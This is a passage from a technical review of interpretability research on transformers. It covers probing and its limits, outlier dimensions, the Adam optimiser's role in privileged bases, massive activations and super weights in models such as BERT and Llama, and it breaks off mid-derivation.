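All three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the large probe can memorise nearly anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

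*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that a high score on random tags may partly reflect the model and not just the probe. Its own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, even though other tests suggested that it was the most selective of the probes compared. The tags are random, but each depends only on the word it is assigned to, and a model's activations encode which word that is.

Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them for probes of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes predict whether copying an activation from the model's written reasoning into a run without that reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could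 do well just by detecting position. To account for this, the control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is available. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses it in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe to read a property from BERT's last layer, erased the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did about as well as always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with erasing the same number of random directions.

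A probe was 85.1% accurate at predicting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. But erasing this information raised BERT's accuracy slightly, from 94.00% to 94.21%, so BERT did not seem to use it at that point.

This conclusion applies only to the layer and task tested. In that test, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing the same property lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for erasing random directions. Erasing it from certain middle layers also harmed performance somewhat. Their method removes only what a linear probe can read, so BERT could have used information that remained in a nonlinear form.

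For some other properties, the method erased too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. The original method erased 779 directions to remove this information, and BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%. But erasing 779 random directions lowered accuracy even further, to 4.7%. Two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, each erased only 41 directions and left accuracies of 79.5% and 86.8%, while erasing 41 random directions had almost no effect. BERT does use grammatical roles to predict words, but much less than the original drop suggested. They did not retest phrase boundaries, but erasing too much would normally exaggerate the damage, so it is unlikely to explain why Elazar and colleagues found no damage from erasing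 them.

### Why no probe can explain a constant

Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. This is roughly right if the probe is powerful enough, but the model may still be using the component.

Let $A$ be a component's activation and $Z$ any label that a researcher might want to read from it. Their mutual information is

$$I(A;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid A),$$

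where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(Z \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the activation. If $A$ has the same value $c$ on every input, seeing it rules nothing out. The two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

A probe computes its answer $g(A)$ from the activation $A$. Here the activation is always $c$, so the answer is always $g(c)$. No probe, however large, can therefore predict any label better than by choosing the most common one every time. This holds whatever the rest of the model does, so it places no limit on how much damage removing the component would do.

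The weight that Yu and colleagues deleted from Llama-7B is an extreme case, because a trained weight has the same value for every input and so by itself carries no information about any particular input.

Most activations do vary, but probes still ignore their usual level. Adding a constant $k$ to an activation leaves its mutual information with every label unchanged:

$$I(A+k;Z) = I(A;Z).$$

In the earlier example, a unit has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe might find something interesting in the small variations, but they would carry the same information if the mean were 0 or 1,000, so no probing result would show that the model depends on the mean being 10.

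Amnesic probing doesn't solve this problem, because it erases only what distinguishes one label from another. Mean projection, for example, finds the direction to erase by taking the average activation for one label and subtracting the average for all the others. A constant channel has the same average in both groups, so the difference is zero and the channel isn't erased. The model is undamaged after the test because the channel it depends on is still there.

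The very large activations in models such as Llama are a slightly different case, because they occur at only a few tokens, often the first. A probe trained on tokens from every position could use them to recognise the first token, but it would learn very little else. Suppose a channel has one value at the first of 1,000 tokens and another value at the remaining 999. Its entropy is

$$-0.001\log_2 0.001 - 0.999\log_2 0.999 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits},$$

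and it cannot carry more information than this about any label. A yes-or-no label that is equally likely to be either has an entropy of 1 bit. Even a probe that recognised the first token perfectly would not show what the model does with the large value there.

Lists of top-activating examples have the same weakness, even for a component that varies a little. If the values of the unit with a mean of 10 follow a bell curve, the highest of a million would be about 10.5. The list would show only what distinguishes inputs that produce 10.5 from those that produce 10. For a channel that is largest at the first token, the list would contain only opening words.

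### Selective units and important units

Probes and top-activating examples draw researchers towards components that respond strongly to something recognisable, but Morcos and colleagues found that such selective units were generally no more important than others in image classifiers. In their network for small photographs, most of the negative correlation between selectivity and importance came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They got similar results when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which can also be high for units that distinguish several classes at once. They warned that methods based on finding the input that most activates a unit might be misleading.

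Part of the disagreement that followed was about how to measure damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit has little effect on accuracy averaged over all classes, but found that it can badly reduce accuracy on particular classes. For example, removing a unit that responded to beds greatly impaired recognition of bed-related classes. However, *Selectivity considered harmful* notes that the class whose accuracy falls is not always the one the unit responds to, and that gains in other classes can hide the loss.

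*Selectivity considered harmful* also tests whether networks need selective units, by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises the units' average selectivity. Penalising selectivity improved one network's accuracy by more than 2%. In another, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 changed accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. Selective units may still help a network learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing them does the most damage early in training.

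In language models, too, what a component responds to can differ from what it does. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identified 27,122 neurons whose activity distinguished literary prose from AI-generated text, but removing them often improved the literary quality of the model's writing. *CRANE* (2026) criticises research on multilingual models for assuming that neurons which respond mainly to one language are also important for that language.

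*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives a more encouraging example, similar to the unit for beds. It studied sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 that each respond to a particular name. Removing one lowered the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 0.67 logits when the answer was that feature's name, and had essentially no effect otherwise. The task as a whole doesn't depend on these features, since removing the top five together reduced the average preference over all prompts only from 3.71 to 3.47, and the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time.

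Researchers can also identify important components first and then look for their function. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six models, and replaced their activations with values from other inputs. Replacing the neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models' grammar deteriorated, but their reasoning was largely intact. In this case, neurons chosen only for their importance had a fairly recognisable role.

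Importance scores are probably more reliable for groups of neurons than for single neurons. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored the importance of neurons for reasoning on two separate halves of a dataset. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.059 for single neurons and 0.781 for groups of about 100. In 90% of the groups tested, removing all the neurons together had the opposite effect from the one predicted by summing their individual scores.

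A score that changes this much from one half of a dataset to the other cannot correlate strongly with selectivity or anything else, so noisy scores might explain some of the weak relationships researchers have found in language models. Noise is much less of a concern when removing a weight turns every output into gibberish, because that effect is far too large to mistake for noise.

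## What do outlier dimensions do?

An outlier dimension is a channel of the residual stream with unusually large values at many tokens. Most transformers that researchers have checked have a few, and removing them often seriously damages the model. Researchers have linked them to token position, word frequency and task-specific knowledge. However, training experiments suggest that transformers trained without them can work about as well.

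### The discovery

In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues looked for outliers in BERT and several related models. Each layer of BERT ends with LayerNorm, a predecessor of RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each channel by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Kovaleva and colleagues counted a channel as an outlier if its gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 channels, had two outliers, channels 308 and 381. Setting their gains and biases to zero in every layer changes only 48 of the model's 110 million weights.

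This raised BERT's average loss on hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53, and so its perplexity from about 10 to 93. Disabling two random channels raised the loss only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, the loss rose from 1.99 to 5.23 with one outlier disabled and to 7.85 with two. The damaged RoBERTa guessed "dinner" when the word "action" was hidden in a passage praising a film's blend of comedy, action and horror.

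Disabling the outliers did so much damage because they occupied the same channels in layer after layer, not just because they were large. When Kovaleva and colleagues instead disabled the 24 largest biases anywhere in BERT, along with the matching gains, the loss rose only to 3.42.

The researchers also fine-tuned BERT on a set of language tasks and then disabled both outliers. Its score for judging how similar two sentences are fell by 44.1 points, from 88.8. But when they disabled the outliers before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points, so the tasks themselves hardly require the outliers.

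Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that outliers also distort a common way of studying models. Researchers often compare two tokens' vectors by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is a sum with one term per channel, so a single large channel can dominate it. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9999, but without the first channel it is zero. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, a model from 2019, one channel supplied 99.6% of the average similarity between random tokens. In the last layer, the most dominant channel had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about zero. Removing it changed which pairs of tokens looked similar almost completely.

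Yet setting that channel to zero in XLNet's last layer had almost no effect on its predictions. *BERT Busters*, by contrast, found that disabling two channels throughout XLNet raised its loss from 5.2 to 8.4. The results probably differ because Timkey and van Schijndel altered one layer at a time, near the end of the model. *BERT Busters* also found that disabling BERT's outliers did little damage in the last layer alone, and more as earlier layers were included.

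Outliers can also interfere with sparse autoencoders, a newer interpretability tool. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that outliers can shift the average activation so far that many of an autoencoder's features never switch on. The same kind of autoencoder had almost no such dead features on GPT-2, but over 70% of its features were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. First subtracting the average activation eliminated the deaths that outliers had caused.

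Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, extended the work to larger models that generate text. They counted a channel as an outlier if its magnitude reached at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. A model with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 outlier values per 2,048-token text, all in six channels. Zeroing the outlier channels raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random channels raised it by about 0.1%. Zeroing the outlier channels also lowered the highest attention weight, on average, from about 40% to about 20%.

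Dettmers and colleagues found that outliers spread gradually as perplexity fell. The spread looked sudden when they plotted it against model size. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions affected rose from 35% to 75%.

These channels make it harder to quantise a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. A simple 8-bit method divides the range from the largest negative to the largest positive value into 254 equal steps. If the largest magnitude is 3, each step is about 0.02, which is small enough to record a value of 0.2. If an outlier raises the maximum to 60, each step is about 0.47, so 0.2 rounds to zero. With 4 bits, each step would be about 8.6. Dettmers and colleagues solved the 8-bit problem by keeping the outlier channels, about 0.1% of the total, at 16 bits. This kept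 a 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity at 12.45, whereas the simple method raised it to 19.08. According to *OffQ* (2026), using 4 bits for weights, activations and stored attention data all at once is still difficult to do reliably.

### Position, frequency and task knowledge

*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) argues that outliers carry information about a token's position in the text. BERT and RoBERTa add a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. In RoBERTa, channels 77 and 588 already stand out in these position vectors, and they stay extreme in every later layer. Luo and colleagues also trained a probe to predict a token's position, and the outliers contributed the most to its predictions. The probe result is fairly weak evidence, because they calculated each channel's contribution by multiplying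 its value by the probe's weight, which favours channels with large values.

They then trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors, and only the model with position vectors developed outliers. But the model without them hardly worked as a language model, with a perplexity of 354.0 compared with 4.3 for the other. Dettmers and colleagues found that better models have more outliers, so this one may have lacked them because it was so poor.

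*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) studied the same two RoBERTa channels, along with BERT's 308 and 381. The size of each outlier correlated with how often the input token had appeared in the training data, much more strongly than for random channels. For channel 381, the correlation was highest in layers 4 to 6, where removing the channel also did the most harm. Channel 308's correlation with frequency was strongest in the early layers, but removing the channel hurt word prediction most in the last few.

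The outliers also affected attention. In an example from layer 10, when the researchers removed both outliers, BERT lost its usual focus on punctuation and special tokens, such as separators. They suggest that this loss explains why BERT performs worse without the outliers, though they did not test this directly.

Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights to test whether word frequency causes outliers. They then measured how accurately the models judged whether one sentence follows from another.

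| Training text | Full model | Without its most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| A separator after each sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Many common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Replacing common words nearly eliminated the damage, which supports the frequency account. However, it also made the text less coherent and the model worse, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain the smaller damage. The second model is harder to explain, because making the separator rarer made the outlier more important. They suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one.

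They also found outliers in a transformer that classifies images. Disabling two channels cut its accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. This kind of model has no vocabulary, so word frequency can't be the only cause of outliers.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, make a better-supported claim about frequency, but it concerns the words a model predicts. They studied the last layer of eight text-generating models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a channel as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Most of these channels are not outliers in earlier layers.

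Pythia-12B had 36 outlier dimensions. When Macocco and colleagues set them to zero, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only the outlier dimensions, the model predicted just 195 different tokens and chose "the" for almost a third of the passages. Its accuracy was 4.7%, compared with less than 0.1% when they kept 36 random dimensions instead.

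A token's logit is a sum over channels, so the researchers could separate the outliers' contribution from the rest. In Pythia-12B, the outliers added about 5 to the logit of "the" even in passages where the model correctly predicted "States", but the other channels raised the logit of "States" enough to make it the top prediction. The outliers therefore work much like a constant bias towards common words, which the rest of the model outweighs when the context calls for something else.

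Checkpoints from Pythia's training suggest that the model favored common words before it used outlier dimensions to do so. After 500 steps, it already predicted common words too often but had almost no outlier dimensions. Many appeared at around 3,000 to 4,000 steps, and removing them began to reduce accuracy only after that.

Five of the eight models fit this account. Removing the outliers lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. It lowered accuracy by 19 points in Stable-12B, but the model then predicted fewer different tokens instead of more. The purpose of the outliers in these three models is unknown.

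*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) proposes that outlier dimensions hold knowledge about the task a model is fine-tuned on. The researchers fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no language tasks. In each fine-tuned model, they found the channel with the highest variance and used it alone to do the task, answering yes if its value was on one side of a threshold. Average accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 79.7% in GPT-2, but from 83.6% to 69.4% in BERT. Lower-ranked outliers in BERT sometimes did much better, and on one task the fifth-largest came within 1% of the full model.

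Rudman and colleagues conclude that a single outlier can drive the model's decisions. But a threshold on one channel is a very simple probe, so it can't show that the model uses that channel. It also seems unlikely that the knowledge has to be in the outliers, at least in BERT, since Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them before fine-tuning with little loss in performance.

### Do these accounts conflict?

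Part of the disagreement comes from using the same name for different channels.

| Study | How it chose the channels | Where | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | The most extreme value in most vectors | All layers of BERT and RoBERTa | Marking position |
| Puccetti and colleagues | Extreme LayerNorm weights and serious damage on removal | All layers of BERT and RoBERTa | Tracking how common the input token is |
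| Macocco and colleagues | A high median value across passages | The last layer of eight text generators | Favouring common words in the output |
| Rudman and colleagues | A variance at least five times the average | Sentence vectors of eight fine-tuned models | Holding the answer to a task |

The explanations based on position and token frequency compete because both have been applied to channels 77 and 588 in RoBERTa. They are hard to separate because the first position in BERT always holds the same special token, which is therefore among the most common. Puccetti and colleagues found much the same correlations without special tokens. They suggest that both mechanisms may contribute, since one of RoBERTa's two outliers matters most in the middle layers and the other near the end.

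The two frequency accounts imply opposite effects from removing the outliers. Without its outliers, BERT predicted common words more often, while most of the text generators predicted them less often. Macocco and colleagues think the different models and definitions may explain this. Their own account is the strongest of the four because it traces the outliers' effect to the output, but it covers only the last layer. The outliers that Dettmers and colleagues found throughout large models are just as critical, and their function is less clear.

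### Why particular channels?

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why it is odd for large values to appear in individual channels. Every block reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting all of these matrices to match changes every channel's value but not the function the model computes, provided that its normalisation treats all channels alike. The architecture therefore gives no channel a special role, and a strong signal should spread over all of them. In a stream with 1,280 channels, a signal of size 100 would typically add only about 3 to each.

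To measure how far a model departs from this, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis,

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]\big)^2},$$

where $x$ ranges over the channels of one token's vector and $\mu$ is their average. Values that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If one of 1,000 channels is enormous and the rest are tiny, it is close to 1,000.

In a trained model with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier channels. LayerNorm was one possible cause, but replacing it with a version that treats all channels alike didn't remove them. Rounding error was another, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, and separate channels would keep such numbers apart. But rotating the finished model, which mixes its channels, barely changed its loss.

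Elhage and colleagues then trained a model in which each read from and write to the stream used its own fixed random rotation. The kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3, and the model performed as well as the original, so a transformer does not need outlier channels, at least at this scale.

The remaining suspect was Adam, the optimiser behind most language models. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's change by the recent size of that weight's gradients:

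$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $m_i$ and $v_i$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant.

Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes. If the gradient for two weights is steadily (1, 0), Adam moves them by (1, 0) times the learning rate. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), and Adam moves the weights by (1, 1) times the learning rate, which is 41% further. SGD would move them the same distance either way. As *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* points out, rotating a network's weights, training it and undoing the rotation gives the same model with SGD but a different one with Adam.

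In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 with different optimisers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's gradient, but only about 3 with SGD. But SGD also produced the worst model, so this comparison has the same weakness as the experiment on RoBERTa without position vectors.

Their next experiment was more convincing. They built OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before rescaling them, so that the rescaling no longer follows the model's own channels. OrthoAdam and a small change to softmax together cut kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. The two changes also made quantisation much easier. Storing the weights of their 1.4-billion-parameter model in 4 bits raised its perplexity only from 13.3 to 13.6, while the same basic quantisation method raised the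 perplexity of the largest standard GPT-2 from 23.2 to 7,982.

Adam is probably not the whole cause. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) minimised outliers by removing normalisation from the transformer block, with no loss of training speed or stability. Model size does not seem to be the cause either. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that outlier dimensions depend on training conditions and are not inherent to scale.

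The largest test in this line of work is a 2025 training run called Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which produced a 1.4-billion-parameter model from a trillion tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the model as the first trained at production scale without extreme outliers. The run replaced Adam with Muon, an optimiser that does not favour individual channels, and also changed the normalisation and the embedding. In a shorter comparison on 100 billion tokens, Muon alone was not enough to prevent outliers.

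*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter model avoided outliers with no loss of performance or efficiency. The model also degraded much less when quantized to 4 bits than a comparison model trained with Adam, but the survey cautions that changes to the architecture may partly explain this difference. The evidence suggests that models can avoid outliers with little or no loss of quality, though 1.4 billion parameters is small for a current language model.

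*S2D* (2026) concludes from similar evidence that the extreme size of outliers is mainly an artefact of optimisation and has no necessary function. This is a reasonable account of their origin, but outliers can still have a function in a model that already has them, and in Pythia-12B they clearly favour common words. Training may have concentrated a useful bias in a few channels when it could have spread it over all of them.

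### Outlier dimensions are not massive activations

Researchers sometimes use "outlier" for massive activations too, but each of these is a single value at one token and one channel. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) defines them as values above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. This model has at most four in a text, in channels 1,415 and 2,533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

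The researchers also searched for outlier dimensions, using a slightly stricter version of the rule from *LLM.int8()*. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none were in the channels with massive activations. The rule requires large values at more than 6% of tokens, which is about 246 tokens in a text of 4,096, so a channel with extreme values at only two tokens would not meet it. Because the two groups don't overlap, the channels with massive activations must have fairly ordinary values at most other tokens.

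Outlier dimensions and massive activations are harder to separate in GPT-2, where Kaul and colleagues found channels with outliers at every position and the most extreme values at the first token. Kurtosis does not distinguish between these two patterns, so their result with OrthoAdam probably reflects both. But their change to softmax, used alone, nearly eliminated the heavy attention to the first token and left the outliers in place. The last-layer outliers that Macocco and colleagues studied directly affect the choice of the next word, whereas massive activations act mainly through attention and perhaps by rescaling other values.

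## How do massive activations and super weights arise, and what breaks without them?

Massive activations arise when a feed-forward block near the start of a model greatly amplifies one kind of input, usually the first token of the text. A super weight is one of the large weights in that block that produce the amplification. Setting either to zero ruins many models. Replacing the activations with their average values does no measurable harm, so the model depends on their usual level rather than on any information they carry about the text.

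### Zero and the mean give opposite results

Mingjie Sun and colleagues named massive activations in 2024 and tested how much two Llama models depend on them. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations in channels 1,415 and 2,533 appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 of 32 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. The researchers changed these values once, where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. They did the same in layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B, which has only two massive activations, both at the first token.

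| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The perplexities are for Wikipedia articles, and the accuracies are averages over five question-answering and reasoning tests. Perplexity becomes infinite if the probability of even one correct token rounds to zero, so an infinite figure doesn't necessarily mean much more damage than 5,729. Accuracy fell to almost the same level in both models. In a control test, zeroing the same number of activations of about median size had no effect.

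Replacing massive activations with their means is harmless because their values hardly vary. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, about 6% of the mean. An activation of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Zeroing massive activations does so much damage partly because normalisation then enlarges the inputs that later blocks receive from all the other channels. Suppose a token has values of 2,557 and −1,507 in the two spike channels and about 0.4 in each of the other 4,094. RMSNorm, with all gains set to one, turns the two large values into about 55 and −32, and the others into less than 0.01. Setting the two large values to zero shrinks the divisor, so each 0.4 becomes 1.0, more than 100 times what the next block normally receives.

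Not every model that has massive activations depends on them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) zeroed them in a wider range of models. Perplexity rose sharply in some but barely changed in others, including most of the models without Llama's kind of gated feed-forward block. The paper found no clear way to predict which models would be damaged. The damage tended to be greater in models where the activations rise quickly in the first few layers, stay level and fall quickly at the end, but Gemma-7B depends on them without following this pattern.

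### Registers in image models

Mingjie Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in some vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In CLIP and DINOv2, the extreme values appear in the same channels across images but in different patches. Zeroing the two largest in CLIP clearly lowered its accuracy, but setting them to their means barely changed it. The researchers found no massive activations in another vision transformer, MAE.

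Some vision transformers also have registers, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. "Vision Transformers Need Registers" (2023), which introduced them, suggested that they gather information about the whole image. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations always appear in the same one of the four registers instead of on patches.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested the original suggestion by replacing every register's vector after every layer with its average over 10,000 training images. This erases any information the registers hold about a particular image.

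| Model size | Accuracy with normal registers | Accuracy with averaged registers |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Base | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Large | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Giant | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The registers therefore seem to supply a fixed offset rather than a summary of the image. The test covers only ImageNet classification, so the registers could still hold details that matter for other tasks.

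### Finding a super weight

Yu and colleagues traced the massive activations in language models back to individual weights. Their method relies on the down-projection, whose output for each channel is a weighted sum:

$$y_k = \sum_i W_{ki}\, z_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of neuron $i$ and $W_{ki}$ is the weight that connects it to channel $k$. If a neuron has a huge value and one of its weights is also unusually large, their product dominates the sum. To find such a weight, the researchers run the model once on any short prompt and look for a layer where the input and output of the down-projection both spike. The position of the input spike gives the neuron $i$, and the position of the output spike gives the channel $k$. They then set the weight $W_{ki}$ to zero and repeat the search until the largest activations have mostly gone.

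In most of the models examined, this turned up no more than three super weights. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, had the most, with six. The super weights had the same coordinates in versions of the models later trained to follow instructions. These coordinates also match the earlier work on activations. The super weight in LLaMA2-7B writes to channel 2,533 and the one in LLaMA2-13B writes to channel 4,743, both of which carry massive activations.

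Yu and colleagues compared removing the super weight from Llama-7B with removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight.

| Change to Llama-7B | Mean accuracy on seven tasks | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

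Compression methods provide some independent support. AWQ, a quantisation method that scales up important weights to protect them, multiplies this weight by 12.

### The damage that restoring the activation doesn't repair

Removing the super weight cuts the massive activation by 75%, but this accounts for only part of the damage to the model. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation in the layer where it first appears, the model recovered about 42% of its lost accuracy.

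Even 42% may be too high, because two of the seven task scores look like copying errors. On those two tasks, the repaired model's accuracy matches the intact model's to two decimal places (56.93% and 70.01%), although its perplexity is still more than 100 times the normal level and it doesn't come close to full recovery on any of the other five tasks. Without those two scores, restoring the activation recovers about 31% of the lost accuracy.

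The super weight writes only to channel 3,968, so all the damage must begin there. If the experiment restored the activation exactly, the remaining damage must come from the same channel at other tokens. There might be a second spike token, such as the first full stop, or the channel's value might shift slightly at every token. Restoring the channel at one group of tokens at a time would distinguish these possibilities, but the experiment restored only the one activation.

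Yu and colleagues also found that, over 500 prompts, removing the super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and made a full stop about five times as likely and a comma about ten times as likely. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the top choice of the model without the super weight was "the", at 9.0%.

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* concludes that super weights suppress stopwords (very common words and punctuation). Removing super weights does make stopwords more likely, but suppressing them may not be a separate function. A model that can no longer use the context does best by guessing common words, so almost any damage of this kind could make "the" more likely. The result would be stronger evidence of a separate function if other, equally severe damage increased stopwords less.

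When the super weights were multiplied by factors between 0 and 3, some factor above 1 improved average accuracy in each model. The gains were tiny, and choosing the best of several factors would tend to produce a small gain by chance.

### Replication and selective training

Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the weights at the coordinates that Yu's group had published for five models, including two OLMo models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. It went from 9.48 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini and became infinite in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

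Because Yu's method uses a single prompt, Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether other inputs identify the same weights. They ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages and recorded which positions in the down-projections produced the largest spikes. Nine positions did so for every passage, and the next most consistent for 63.3% of them. The spikes are therefore a stable feature of the model, but the removal test in OLMo-1B covered only two weights, so some of the nine may not be critical.

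The paper then tested whether training only such important weights is a good way to adapt the model to a new task. The experiments trained between 100 and 8,192 selected weights in OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy and froze the rest.

| Weights trained in OLMo-1B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.65% |
| 100 super-weight positions | 25.30% |
| 4,096 super-weight positions | 26.30% |
| 4,096 random positions in the same matrices | 64.18% |
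| A coordinated low-rank update to the same matrices | 68.77% |

Training only the selected weights reduced the model to guessing, while training the same number of random ones improved it slightly. The random control rules out the small number of trained weights as the cause, though it comes from a single run. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that changing the selected weights while everything around them stays fixed breaks relationships the model depends on. More than a third of the selected weights changed by over 10%.

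The name "super weight" is misleading here. Yu and colleagues list only two in OLMo-1B, so almost all of the 4,096 weights in the set must be other weights, which Subramanian and colleagues describe as the top ones by magnitude. The experiment mainly shows that training only very large weights is harmful. Subramanian and colleagues also tried training each selected weight together with its eight neighbours in the matrix, which didn't help. This is unsurprising because the order of rows and columns is arbitrary, so adjacent weights have no special connection.

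### How a feed-forward block squares its input

Shangwen Sun and colleagues (2026) worked out how the block turns an ordinary input into an enormous output. They call the block a directional quadratic amplifier because it squares the part of the input that points in one particular direction.

Let $h$ be a token's vector after normalisation. Each neuron has two sets of weights, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and computes

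$$z_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

SiLU, the gating function, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so 10 becomes 9.9995, and reduces large negative numbers almost to zero. If the gate's input is large and positive, the neuron's value is therefore close to a simple product:

$$z_i \approx (g_i\cdot h)(u_i\cdot h).$$

For the neurons that produce the spikes, $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in nearly the same direction. If $u_i = c\,g_i$ for some number $c$, the product becomes $c\,(g_i\cdot h)^2$, so doubling the input quadruples the neuron's value. The down-projection then multiplies this value by $W_{ki}$. If that weight is unusually large, it is a super weight and channel $k$ receives a massive activation.

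Adding up all the neurons gives the channel's full output:

$$y_k \approx h^{\top} U_k\, h, \qquad U_k=\sum_i W_{ki}\, g_i u_i^{\top}.$$

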